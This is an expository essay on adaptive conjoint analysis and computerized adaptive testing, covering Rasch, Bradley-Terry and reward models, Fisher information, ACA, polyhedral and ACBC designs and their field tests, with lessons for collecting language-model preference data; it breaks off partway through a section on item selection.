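# Lessons from adaptive conjoint analysis and computerized adaptive testing for collecting preference data

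## How answers become measurements

Adaptive conjoint analysis and computerized adaptive testing measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as how much a shopper cares about battery life or how well a student can do algebra. Both methods estimate these things from a person's answers and choose each new question based on the answers so far, so a short interview can be as informative as a long one. Market researchers developed the first method and educational testers the second, and each group has used its own for around forty years, long enough to learn its weaknesses.

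Developers of language models have a similar problem. They train and evaluate models on large numbers of human judgements about which of two outputs is better, and good judgements are expensive. Choosing the pairs adaptively (active selection) is an obvious way to save money. How far the older fields' experience applies depends partly on how similar the methods are, and nearly all of the mathematics is the same.

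### A product, an ability and a preference

Conjoint analysis is a survey method that uses people's judgements about whole products, or pairs of them, to infer how much each feature matters. *Managerial Overview of Conjoint Analysis* (Orme, 2010) uses a laptop as an example. To one buyer, a Dell with a 750 GB drive, a seven-hour battery, an 11-inch display and a price of 899 dollars might be worth 20 points for the brand, 50 for the drive, 5 for the battery, 15 for the display and 30 for the price, for a total of 120. Each of these numbers is a part-worth, the amount that one level of one feature adds to the product's utility, or overall attractiveness to that buyer. The survey shows a complete laptop and asks how likely the buyer is to purchase it, from 0 to 100, or shows several and asks which one the buyer would choose. The analyst then infers the part-worths from the answers rather than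 asking buyers to state them, which they probably couldn't do.

Orme's full list has four brands and three levels for each of four other features, which allows 324 different laptops. If part-worths simply add up, there are only sixteen to estimate, and eighteen to twenty-four well-chosen laptops are enough for each respondent. The saving is larger for products with more features. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes a credit-card study with twelve features whose levels combine into 186,624 possible cards. The researchers used 64 of those, and each respondent judged only eight and also rated the features directly. These savings depend on the part-worths adding up. An additive model cannot represent a buyer who wants a large display only if the battery is also large, and collecting more answers will not help if the analyst keeps using that model.

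An ability test usually estimates one number per person. The count of right answers is a good enough measure when everyone takes the same test, but not when people answer different questions (called items), because seven out of ten on hard items may show more ability than nine out of ten on easy ones. Testers therefore need to measure each item's difficulty on the same scale as ability, which they normally do in advance by trying the items on a large sample of people.

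A preference label is an annotator's recorded judgement that one language-model output is better than another. The annotator can be a person or a model. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training models with human feedback, opens with two models' responses to the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. The audience has to say which poem is better. Developers use preferences because questions like this have no answer key. They use the labels to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

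### The adaptive loop

An adaptive design is any scheme in which earlier answers determine later questions. It has five steps, whatever the subject:

1. Start with a belief about the hidden quantity. For an unknown examinee, this can be the spread of ability in the population.
2. Choose the question that looks most useful under the current belief.
3. Ask it and record the answer.
4. Update the belief.
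5. Stop if the estimate is precise enough or the respondent has answered enough questions. Otherwise go back to step 2.

A fixed questionnaire also requires most of these steps, but its author settles step 2 once, before anyone answers. In an adaptive design, step 2 depends on all the respondent's earlier answers, including mistaken and careless ones.

The steps can be changed separately. A designer can change the rule for choosing questions and keep the model that interprets the answers, or estimate the final scores with a different method from the one used during the interview. But steps 2 and 4 both need a model that links the hidden quantity to the probability of each response. Without one, nobody can judge a question's usefulness or learn from its answer.

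### The models

For choices among products the usual link is the logit choice model. Give each option $i$ a utility $v_i$. The probability that a person picks $i$ from a set of options $S$ is then

$$P(i \text{ from } S) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{v_k}}$$

In conjoint analysis, $v_i$ is the sum of the product's part-worths. Differences on this scale are much smaller than Orme's illustrative points. A laptop with an advantage of 1 over a single rival wins 73% of the time. If a third laptop is exactly as attractive as the weaker one, the shares become about 58%, 21% and 21%, but the odds between the original two stay the same. The rule that these odds stay constant is called Luce's choice axiom, after the psychologist Duncan Luce, and the formula follows from it. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that Luce did not think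 the axiom held everywhere. He expected complicated choices, which people make in stages by narrowing the field, to depend on how they narrow it.

Testing has its own family of models under the name item response theory (IRT), which gives the probability of a response from the person's trait and the item's difficulty and other properties. The simplest member is the Rasch model. If person $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and item $j$ has difficulty $\beta_j$, then

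$$P(i \text{ answers } j \text{ correctly}) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between a person's ability and an item's difficulty into a probability of success between 0 and 1. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and someone 2.2 units above it has a 90% chance.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_j$ for each item, so that the probability becomes $\sigma(a_j(\theta_i - \beta_j))$. An item with high discrimination separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it sharply, and an item with low discrimination hardly separates them. The extra parameter changes how one should score a test. In the Rasch model, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, proves, the number of right answers on a given set of items contains everything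 the answers can reveal about ability. With unequal discriminations it does not, and right answers to the sharper items should count for more. (For multiple-choice tests a third parameter is common, a floor under the probability to allow for guessing.)

The Bradley-Terry model describes contests between two objects of the same kind: two chess players, two essays, two poems. Each object has a positive strength $\pi$, and it wins in proportion to its share of the pair's total. Write $\theta$ for the logarithm of $\pi$, and then divide top and bottom by $e^{\theta_j}$:

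$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

$$\phantom{P(i \text{ beats } j)} = \frac{e^{\theta_i - \theta_j}}{1 + e^{\theta_i - \theta_j}} = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

This is the Rasch model with a second object in place of the test item. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth interpret it as giving $i$ a test whose difficulty equals the strength of $j$. The first line is also the logit choice model with two options. *Pairwise Comparison Modeling* (Betancourt, 2024) therefore treats a match between two teams, a student's attempt at a test question and a consumer's choice between two products as the same kind of data.

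All of these formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction and the zero point is arbitrary. In the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter's example, a chess rating of 1600 does not mean twice the strength of 800. The formulas also place all objects on a single line, but the results of real contests sometimes don't fit on one. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern.

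A standard reward model keeps the Bradley-Terry equation and changes where the scores come from. In the form Lambert gives, the probability that an annotator prefers output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ in reply to prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is a learned function, in practice a neural network that takes the prompt and the output and returns a number. An ordinary Bradley-Terry analysis of a hundred essays scores only those essays, while a reward model can score a text that nobody has ever compared with anything. Conjoint analysis also learns a function, a simple sum of part-worths that gives a utility for laptops no respondent saw. In both methods, each answer affects estimates for items outside the pair being compared. One label on two goldfish poems changes the network's weights and therefore the scores of texts the annotator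 never read, which can make those scores more or less accurate.

Several fields arrived at this mathematics separately. Hamilton and colleagues recount that Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 for chess tournaments, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Luce's axiom followed in 1959 and Georg Rasch's test model in 1960. In the 1970s, testers began to build computerized adaptive tests, and marketing academics turned a 1964 theory by Luce and John Tukey into conjoint analysis. Richard Johnson's company, Sawtooth Software, released Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA) in 1985, according to its *A Short History of Conjoint Analysis* (2010). ACA uses respondents' earlier answers to choose two profiles, then asks how strongly they prefer one over the other. Work on language models came last. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026)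 includes preference alignment among the Bradley-Terry model's applications.

### How much one answer is worth

If the questioner can already predict an answer, there is little point in asking for it. Statisticians make this exact with Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer is expected to narrow an estimate. The derivation for the Rasch model is short. Call the answer $Y$, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let $p$ be the predicted probability of a right answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning*, the chapter on estimation in the same textbook, shows that each answer pulls the ability estimate by $Y - p$, the observed result minus the predicted one. Fisher information is the average square of that pull, which is simply the variance of a yes-or-no answer:

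$$I = p(1-p)$$

The same expression, $p(1-p)$, gives the information a Bradley-Terry comparison provides about the difference between the two scores. In the two-parameter model it becomes $a_j^2\,p(1-p)$, so an item with twice the discrimination provides four times as much information at the same $p$. Information from separate answers adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

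| Probability of the likelier answer | Gap between the two scores | Information, p(1 − p) | Questions needed to equal 100 even ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 113 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 278 |

This is why adaptive designs in all of these fields drift towards questions that split people nearly evenly. A question that nine people in ten would answer the same way yields about a third as much information as an even one. But the curve is very flat at the top, and a question with two-to-one odds yields only a ninth less than an even one. Once a designer has avoided lopsided questions, seeking perfect balance adds almost nothing.

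Suppose an adaptive ability test starts from the standard assumption that abilities in the population follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best first item has difficulty 0. If the examinee gets it right, the most probable ability rises to 0.40, so the next item should have a difficulty of about 0.40. Another right answer raises the estimate to 0.74, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.07. Without the starting assumption, a single right answer would send the estimate to infinity, because a higher ability always makes a right answer more likely. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 takes about 40 items whose difficulty exactly matches the examinee's ability, or over 110 items that the examinee has a 90% chance of getting right. A real adaptive test needs somewhat more than 40, because the tester does not yet know the examinee's ability when choosing the early items.

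In a conjoint survey, a choice between two identical laptops reveals nothing about any part-worth, even though $p = 0.5$ gives $p(1-p)$ its maximum value. The formula measures information about the gap between two utilities. To measure information about the part-worths, the analyst has to multiply $p(1-p)$ by a term for how the two products differ, feature by feature, and that term is zero for identical products. The same problem arises with a reward model and two nearly identical outputs. A good question therefore needs options that have similar overall appeal but very different features.

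### Measuring people and measuring objects

Methods that share this equation differ in what their scores describe. In conjoint analysis, the scores describe the respondent. The laptop's features are known in advance, and the answers are used to estimate how much this buyer values them, so each buyer gets a separate set of part-worths. Scores on an ability test also describe the respondent. The item difficulties are already known, so every answer helps estimate a single number, the examinee's ability.

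In comparative judgement, a way of marking schoolwork, judges look at two pieces at a time and say which is better, and the scores belong to the pieces, not the judges. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) gives a typical size, based on what the largest platform for the method asks of schools. Judges make 1,000 comparisons for 100 pieces of work, out of 4,950 possible pairs, so each piece appears in 20 comparisons. (Adaptive comparative judgement, or ACJ, chooses the pairs from earlier results.) The analyst pools the decisions of several judges, and the Bradley-Terry equation has no term for who was judging.

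One reasonable argument for leaving the judge out of the model is that comparison removes a judge's overall severity. Andrich's 1978 paper *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* discusses a remark by the psychologist Louis Thurstone about people who grade handwriting. A grader in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimen A and specimen B. If the mood adds the same amount $m$ to both, the grader compares $\theta_A + m$ with $\theta_B + m$, and $m$ cancels out of the difference. This happens before any analysis, which is an advantage over asking for marks out of ten.

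The cancellation works only for influences that affect both objects equally. Andrich (2002), in *Comparisons vs. Preferences*, later used two cups of coffee to distinguish comparisons from preferences. A drinker's judgment of which cup is sweeter should not depend on how they like their coffee, but their preference does, because people choose the cup nearer to their own ideal. Andrich wanted separate words and models for the two cases, and complained that the literature on choice, including Luce, had conflated them by modeling preferences without a term for the person.

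Most preference labelling for language models also combines them. Developers want scores for outputs, and they pool labels from many annotators. Like the essay model, which has no term for the judge, the standard reward model has no term for the annotator. Some of the developers' questions, such as which of two answers contains the arithmetic mistake, are like the sweetness question. Asking which poem is better is much closer to asking which cup the drinker prefers. Lambert lists what affects the single score: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the labelling interface.

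Disagreement means different things in different kinds of measurement. Two shoppers who choose different laptops have different part-worths, and a conjoint study is designed to measure that difference. When two judges disagree about an essay, the pooled model treats their disagreement as noise around one true difference. Suppose that, given a short output and a long one, half the annotators in a pool always prefer the short one and half always prefer the long one. Each annotator's answer is completely predictable, but the pooled labels split evenly, so the model gives both outputs the same score. This pair is also the most informative one by the formula $p(1-p)$, so a rule that looks only for near-even odds would keep choosing it.

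## How adaptive conjoint analysis chooses the next question

Adaptive conjoint analysis goes back to a 1977 study for the US Department of Defense, which wanted to make military careers more attractive. About 1,300 young men answered questions on 12 features of a military career, with 38 levels in total, at terminals connected to a central computer by telephone. Computer time and telephone calls were expensive, so the researchers began to look for the shortest interview that would still reveal each person's part-worths. Sawtooth Software's *The ACA/Web v6.0 Technical Paper* (2007) recounts this history and shows why a full interview would be so long. A product with 12 features at four levels each has 35 part-worths to estimate, once the analyst has fixed the zero points and the scale. At three answers per part-worth, a common rule of thumb, the respondent would face 105 questions, many of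 them hard.

ACA reduces the burden by asking easy questions first and using the answers to decide which hard ones to ask.

### ACA step by step

The respondent begins the interview by rating how much they like the levels of each feature, such as four brands of computer. The researcher can skip these ratings for features whose levels have an obvious order, such as price.

Respondents then rate the importance of each attribute by saying how much the difference between the levels they like most and least matters to them. The ratings refer to specific levels because the importance of an attribute such as price depends on the range of prices. Price hardly matters if every airline ticket between two cities costs between 100 and 101 dollars, but it matters a great deal if tickets range from 10 to 1,000 dollars.

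The software builds a rough set of part-worths from these ratings. Sawtooth Software's *Details of ACA Utility Estimation* explains that the software centres the ratings within each feature, so that 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 0 and −1. It also uses the importance ratings to weight the features.

The trade-off questions come next. The respondent sees two products and indicates on a graded scale which is better and by how much. The first pairs usually differ on two features. The software allows up to five, but according to Sawtooth's evidence, using more than three usually confuses respondents enough to cancel the gain in information.

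After each answer, the software updates the part-worths by regression. Write $w$ for the current list of part-worths and $x$ for the difference between the two products, with 1 for a feature that only the first has, −1 for a feature that only the second has and 0 for the rest. The predicted answer is $\hat a = xw$ and the real answer is $a$. In the form that Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, take from Sawtooth's documentation, the update is

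$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{a - \hat a}{1 + xMx'}\,Mx', \qquad M = (I + X'X)^{-1}$$

where $X$ stacks all the earlier pairs and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the opening ratings. The new estimate is the old one plus a correction in proportion to the surprise, $a - \hat a$.

For example, a laptop bag might have three optional features, with starting part-worths of 3 for a handle, 2 for a mesh pocket and 5 for a phone holder. The software first asks about the handle and the pocket, the closest pair, with a predicted difference of 1. If the respondent prefers the handle by 4, that is 3 more than predicted. With no earlier pairs, the formula adds 1 to the handle and subtracts 1 from the pocket, leaving them at 4 and 1. The closest pair not yet asked is then the handle and the phone holder, at 4 and 5. If the respondent had instead preferred the pocket by 2, the estimates would have become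 2 for the handle and 3 for the pocket, and the next pair would have been the pocket and the phone holder. Corrections shrink as answers accumulate, so if the software asked the first pair again and the answer was again 3 points off, each part-worth would move by only 0.6.

Choosing the closest pair is called utility balance. Evenly matched pairs are the most informative when respondents simply choose between the options, but ACA asks for a rating, which makes the rule harder to justify. In least-squares regression, the precision of the estimates depends on which features the pairs contrast, not on how the respondent answered. Sawtooth Software acknowledges that a rule for minimizing variance therefore could not use the earlier answers. It adopted utility balance by analogy with choice questions and for practical reasons. Respondents feel that the interview takes their answers into account,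 their ratings stay away from the ends of the scale, and close pairs are useful if an analyst later wants to use only the direction of each answer. The software also shows each pair of features and each pair of levels equally often, which keeps the design nearly orthogonal, meaning that the features vary almost independently of one another. Hauser and Toubia argue that with rated pairs, utility balance tends to waste information and also biases the part-worths.

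The interview can end with the respondent saying how likely they are to buy each of a few whole products, ranging from the one they are predicted to like least to the one they are predicted to like best. These answers are used to scale the part-worths so that they can predict purchases.

The final estimates can come from a separate calculation instead of the running update. Early versions of ACA gave the opening ratings and the pairs equal weight in one regression. Version 4 could set the weights to best fit the purchase questions, and version 5 estimated the two sets of part-worths separately and combined them according to how much information each contained. Sawtooth Software now considers hierarchical Bayes superior, and its *ACA/Hierarchical Bayes v3.0 Technical Paper* (2006) describes a separate module for it. Hierarchical Bayes estimates everyone's part-worths together and uses the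 spread of tastes in the whole sample to make each person's estimates more stable.

Sawtooth Software notes that many researchers have suspected the importance ratings are the weakest part of the method. Respondents tend to rate everything as important, which reduces the measured differences between features, and they have to rate the first features before they have seen the rest. From version 6 of the software, researchers could leave these questions out and choose the pairs using the average part-worths of earlier respondents.

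ACA was the world's most widely used conjoint technique in the 1990s, according to Sawtooth Software's *What Is Adaptive Conjoint Analysis?*. Hauser and Toubia report that it still accounted for 37% of the company's sales in 2001, although Sawtooth's customers were moving to choice-based conjoint (CBC), in which respondents pick one of several products. The estimation methods had improved repeatedly by then, but the rule for choosing questions had not changed since ACA's first version, an Apple II program from the late 1970s.

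### Polyhedral design

Utility balance depends only on the predicted answer, so two pairs can be equally balanced even though one of them concerns a feature whose value is already clear. Polyhedral design tracks what is still unknown by keeping the set of all part-worths that agree with every answer so far, and it picks questions that shrink this set quickly. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) extended this method to choice questions.

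With two part-worths, we can draw the set on paper. The horizontal axis shows what a handle is worth to a buyer, in dollars, and the vertical axis shows what a phone holder is worth. If each is worth between 0 and 30 dollars, the buyer's true values lie somewhere in a square.

The first question offers two bags at the same price, one with only the handle and one with only the phone holder. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right separates buyers who would choose the handle from those who would choose the phone holder. This buyer chooses the handle, which rules out everything above the diagonal and leaves a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (30, 0) and (30, 30).

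The working estimate is the triangle's analytic centre, the point that maximizes the geometric mean of the distances to the sides. In a triangle this is the average of the corners, which here gives 20 dollars for the handle and 10 for the phone holder. The triangle is longest along the diagonal, so the best cut runs through the centre at right angles to that diagonal, along the line where the two values add up to 30 dollars. The second question is therefore a choice between a bag with both features and a plain bag that costs 30 dollars less.

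The buyer chooses the bag with both. The remaining possible values form a smaller triangle, with corners at (15, 15), (30, 0) and (30, 30), a quarter of the area of the original square. At its centre, the handle is worth 25 dollars and the phone holder 15. The handle must now be worth at least 15 dollars, but the phone holder could still be worth anything from 0 to 30. Because the triangle's longest axis is vertical, the third question should compare a bag with the phone holder to one without it for 15 dollars less. A question about the handle could also remove about half of the area, but it would leave the phone holder's value nearly as uncertain as before.

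With more part-worths, the set becomes a many-sided solid called a polyhedron. To find its longest axis exactly, a computer would have to list all the corners, which takes far too long between two questions. Toubia and colleagues instead fit an ellipsoid around the analytic centre, since its axes are easy to compute. The two points where the longest axis meets the polyhedron's boundary represent two possible buyers with very different tastes. For each buyer, the algorithm finds the product that buyer would like best among those whose total value, calculated with the part-worths at the centre, stays within a set limit. The respondent then chooses between the two products. They are about equally attractive to someone whose part-worths lie at the centre, but a real respondent's part-worths rarely lie exactly there, so respondents seldom find the two equally attractive. When a question offers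 four products, the algorithm uses the ends of the two longest axes.

An earlier version from 2003 uses ACA's rated pairs. A rating fixes the exact difference between two products, so each answer reduces the set to a slice of itself. After enough questions the set is empty, and the software has to choose questions in some other way. When respondents choose between products instead of rating them, each answer removes only part of the set, and the algorithm picks questions so that some of the set remains whichever answer they give.

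### Allowing for wrong answers

A cut is permanent, which is a problem if the respondent makes a mistake. Suppose the buyer in the example values the handle at 8 dollars and the phone holder at 26, but clicked on the wrong bag in the first question. The buyer's true values then lie above the diagonal, in the half that the algorithm has discarded. No matter how many questions follow, the closest the estimate can get is the point on the diagonal where each feature is worth 17 dollars.

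Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, solved this by not fully believing any answer. They assume that a respondent picks the best of $J$ products with some probability $c$, and each of the others with an equal share of the remainder. If the question splits the set evenly, Bayes' rule then says to put a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{Jc - 1}{J - 1}$$

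on the smaller set that the answer implies, and $1 - \alpha$ on the set as it was before. With two bags and $c = 0.9$, the weight $\alpha$ is 0.8.

After two questions there are four sets to keep. The set that uses both answers gets a weight of 0.64, the two that use only one answer get 0.16 each, and the original square, which uses neither, gets 0.04. The estimate is the weighted average of their centres, which changes the handle's estimated value from 25 dollars to 23 and leaves the phone holder's at 15. The change is small, but the half above the diagonal keeps some probability, so later answers can move the estimate back there. The method also finds the longest axis by averaging the sets' axes, with more weight on those of the more credible sets.

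The amount of computation grows quickly because the number of sets doubles with every question, reaching 65,536 after sixteen. Once the calculation had taken a second, Toubia and colleagues kept only the sets with the largest weights. They set $c$ from a pretest and found in simulations that its exact value made little difference unless it implied that respondents answered almost at random or made almost no mistakes.

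The 2007 paper also showed that the original polyhedral method was Bayesian, with two strong assumptions: all part-worths in the starting set are equally likely, and respondents never make mistakes. Later Bayesian designs, such as the sequential designs of Yu and others (2011), drop both assumptions. They use a probability distribution over the part-worths and look for the question expected to narrow it most, which can require heavy computation. Sauré and Vielma's ellipsoidal method (2019) simplifies the computation by approximating the distribution as normal. The contours of a normal distribution are ellipsoids, so the method keeps the centre and axes of the polyhedral picture, but the ellipsoid marks where the part-worths probably lie rather than where they must lie.

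### Adaptive choice-based conjoint

All of these methods assume that people add up part-worths, which Sawtooth Software came to doubt. *The Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint (ACBC) Technical Paper* (Sawtooth Software, 2014) reports that respondents in ordinary CBC surveys typically spend 12 to 15 seconds on each choice once they have warmed up, far too little to weigh several products on many features. In one study with nine features, a simple rule could explain 85% of the choices: the respondent looked only for the presence or absence of at most four levels. ACBC tries to find such rules and to ask its questions about products that satisfy them. It has three main stages.

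1. **Build your own.** The respondent configures a preferred product from a menu in which better features cost more. The software then creates a pool of similar products. For each one it takes the configured product, picks a few features at random and changes them to other levels, also at random. It adds up the prices of the features and shifts the total randomly, by up to 30% for example, so that good products usually cost more but price still varies enough for the analyst to measure its effect.

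2. **Screening.** The respondent sees three to five of these products at a time, on about seven screens, and marks each as a possibility or not. If someone keeps rejecting products with a certain level, the software asks whether that level is unacceptable. If they accept only one level of a feature, it asks whether that level is a must. All later products follow the rules that the respondent confirms. ACA users had been too quick to call levels unacceptable when they merely disliked them, so ACBC offers only rules that fit the earlier answers, and the respondent can confirm only one per screen.

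3. **Choice tournament.** The surviving products compete in groups of three, and each winner goes on to the next round. With 16 survivors, this takes about eight choices. The screen greys out any feature on which all three products agree, which directs attention to the less important features that still differ.

An optional fourth stage asks how likely the respondent is to buy some of the products, to help predict when they would buy nothing.

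ACBC adapts by starting near the respondent's favourite and applying rules the respondent has confirmed. It does not use a running estimate of part-worths, which the analyst estimates afterwards. Sawtooth concedes that ACBC's designs are inferior to those of ordinary CBC by the usual statistical standards, but those standards assume that respondents choose by adding up part-worths. Sawtooth's customers had run more than 1,500 ACBC studies by 2014.

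### Tests against other questionnaires

The most recent direct comparison clearly favours ACBC. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on food processors with 100 to 110 people in each of four groups. Two groups answered an ordinary CBC survey with 14 choices, and two answered ACBC. Within each pair, one group's answers were hypothetical and the other's could determine a real prize (incentive alignment). Everyone then made further choices that could win them a food processor, and the researchers counted how often the part-worths predicted the product each person picked.

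| Products to choose from | CBC, hypothetical | ACBC, hypothetical | CBC, real prize | ACBC, real prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 38% | 26% | 41% |
| 6 | 26% | 39% | 34% | 50% |
| 6, or none of them | 23% | 35% | 37% | 46% |

In the same researchers' laboratory study of pizza menus, which offered real prizes, ACBC predicted 49% of choices among 16 menus and CBC predicted 22%. The gap was smaller for PlayStation bundles, where ACBC predicted 57% and CBC 49%. Comparisons in 2009, 2015 and 2016 had also found that ACBC predicted better when the answers were hypothetical. Predicting other people's choices was harder. When the researchers used the hypothetical food-processor surveys to forecast how a separate sample would divide its choices, ACBC had smaller errors than CBC in three tasks and slightly larger ones in two.

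It is hard to say how much of this comes from adapting the questions, because ACBC interviews also take longer than CBC ones, contain several kinds of question, set prices differently, and are more enjoyable for respondents. The extra length alone is unlikely to explain the result, since Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues found that CBC predictions mostly stopped improving after a certain number of choices. But none of these studies took respondents through ACBC's three stages with products built around another person's favourite, which would have separated the effect of the format from that of the adaptation.

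Tests of polyhedral design come closer to isolating the effect of how questions are chosen, because all respondents see the same kind of question. The first field experiment, in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (2003), by Toubia, Simester, Hauser and Dahan, concerned laptop bags with nine optional features and a price of 70 or 100 dollars. Of its 330 respondents, 88 answered a fixed orthogonal set of rated pairs, 80 answered pairs chosen by ACA, which led to noticeably different part-worths, and the rest answered polyhedral pairs. The researchers tested the part-worths on held-out questions and on a real choice, in which respondents picked a bag worth about 100 dollars. Both tests supported the polyhedral questions. In the paper's simulations, polyhedral questions were best or tied for best in short interviews, but efficient fixed designs sometimes did better in long ones.

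For choice questions, the main field test is the 2007 paper's study of wine, with 2,255 knowledgeable wine drinkers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each person answered two sets of questions, each designed by a different method, and later ranked six cases of wine, which most of them had a small chance of winning. The study could therefore compare methods within each person, using a real outcome. Toubia and colleagues measured success by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. The original polyhedral method reached 0.468, against 0.430 for a fixed orthogonal design. The probabilistic version reached 0.483 in Australia and New Zealand, against 0.449 for a fixed design tuned to average tastes in a pretest. In the two American panels, the figures for the same two methods were 0.300 and 0.293, and the fixed design did slightly better in one of those panels.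 Across all panels, the advantages of both adaptive methods over the fixed designs fell just short of significance at the 5% level.

Changing the estimation method made a larger difference than any change in the questions. On the same answers, the average correlation was 0.411 with hierarchical Bayes and 0.350 with the analytic centre. Small differences in the questions could still affect a business decision. The American wineries wanted to know what would happen if they sold wine with screw caps at a 10-dollar discount. The predicted market share was 44.3% with the fixed questions and 39.8% with the adaptive ones.

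Orme and King also tested a hybrid method of adaptive questioning and found no significant difference. That is not surprising if the gains were as small as those in the wine study, which even 2,255 respondents were barely enough to detect.

Simulations help explain why the gains are so uneven, because the researcher knows the true part-worths and controls how often respondents make mistakes. In 2004, Toubia and colleagues simulated 1,000 respondents per condition, each answering 16 questions with four products per question. An "accurate" respondent with average tastes would nearly always choose the best level of a feature over the worst when nothing else differed, while an error-prone one would do so 73% of the time. The table shows the error in the part-worths estimated by hierarchical Bayes, where 1 means an error as large as the average part-worth.

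| Simulated respondents | Polyhedral | Random questions | Fixed orthogonal | Fixed, tuned to a pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, varied tastes | 0.570 | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 |
| Accurate, similar tastes | 0.418 | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 |
| Error-prone, varied tastes | 0.928 | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.883 |
| Error-prone, similar tastes | 1.033 | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.018 |

Adapting to each person helps when the answers are accurate and hurts when they are not, because each mistake misdirects the questions that follow. Variation in taste matters less than one might expect. When respondents make many mistakes and want similar things, a fixed questionnaire is the best of the four. The probabilistic version removed most of this weakness in the 2007 simulations. In the condition with error-prone respondents and similar tastes, modelling mistakes and starting from a reasonable guess about the population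 brought the error down from 0.630 to 0.595, level with the fixed designs. (The error-prone respondents in those simulations were more reliable than the ones in 2004, choosing the better level about 88% of the time.)

Real respondents seem to fall between the two extremes. In 2004 Toubia and colleagues also used polyhedral questions in a survey of 354 potential students for a business school that was redesigning its executive programmes. Each person made 12 choices among four programmes, and 95% of those who started this part finished it. By the same measure, the average respondent would have chosen the better level of a feature about 95% of the time. Because the school needed a single questionnaire, the study had no comparison group and could show only that the method was practical. Part-worths from the analytic centre reproduced every choice, but they would have done so even if people had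 clicked at random, because the algorithm ensures that some part-worths always fit all the answers.

The column for random questions complicates the case for adaptation. With accurate respondents and varied tastes, polyhedral questions had 30% less error than the fixed orthogonal design but only 4% less than random questions. Toubia and colleagues give two reasons why random questions did so well. First, an orthogonal design is most efficient only when all part-worths are zero, meaning respondents have no preferences, and it becomes less efficient as preferences get stronger. Second, random questions differ between respondents, so together they cover more trade-offs, and hierarchical Bayes can use one person's answers to improve the estimates for others.

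## How adaptive tests choose the next item

An ability test is easier to adapt than a conjoint interview because it usually estimates one number instead of dozens of part-worths, and because the tester can measure each question's properties before the examinee sees it. A computerized adaptive test (CAT) runs the usual adaptive loop, but draws its questions from a bank of items whose difficulties are already known.

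### The item bank

Testers calibrate the first items on a large sample of people, estimating each item's difficulty and, in richer models, its discrimination. Later they can mix new items into the live test. Wise and Kingsbury (2000), in *Practical Issues in Developing and Maintaining a Computerized Adaptive Testing Program*, recommend treating the abilities estimated from the old items as exact, so that only the new item's difficulty is unknown. If people with an ability of 0.5 answer the new item correctly 38% of the time, the Rasch model gives it a difficulty of 1, because $\sigma(0.5 - 1) = 0.38$. This puts the new item on the same scale as the rest of the bank, so two examinees can answer entirely different items and still get comparable scores.

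In the 1970s, a bank of 100 items seemed large enough. Wise and Kingsbury report that by 2000 many adaptive tests had more than 1,000 items, and at least one licensing exam rotated pools of more than 2,000 each. The Graduate Management Admission Council, which runs the GMAT for business schools, reports in *GMAT Focus Edition* that an item takes about 12 months to develop on average. Han and Huh write in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* that a programme with fewer than 100 examinees a year may never collect enough answers to build a usable bank.

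An item bank also needs maintenance because its scale can drift. In Wise and Kingsbury's example, a programme tightens its time limit and examinees rush the last few items, so new items near the end of the test look harder than they are. The next year, testers use those items to calibrate others, which spreads the error and makes comparisons between years unreliable. Wise and Kingsbury advise testers to vary the position of new items, avoid time limits and recalibrate some old items from time to time.

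Calibration also works when the examinees are language models. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that used IRT to pick 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and accurately estimated models' performance from those alone.

### One step in numbers

The school tests that Wise and Kingsbury describe start from the student's previous score if there is one, then try the average for the student's grade, and otherwise use a fixed level. Suppose the tester knows nothing about the examinee and, as in the earlier example, assumes a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The starting estimate is then 0. For simplicity, the bank has three Rasch items.

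| Item difficulty | Chance of a right answer at ability 0 | Information at ability 0 | Information at ability 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.159 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | already asked |
| 1.5 | 18% | 0.149 | 0.187 |

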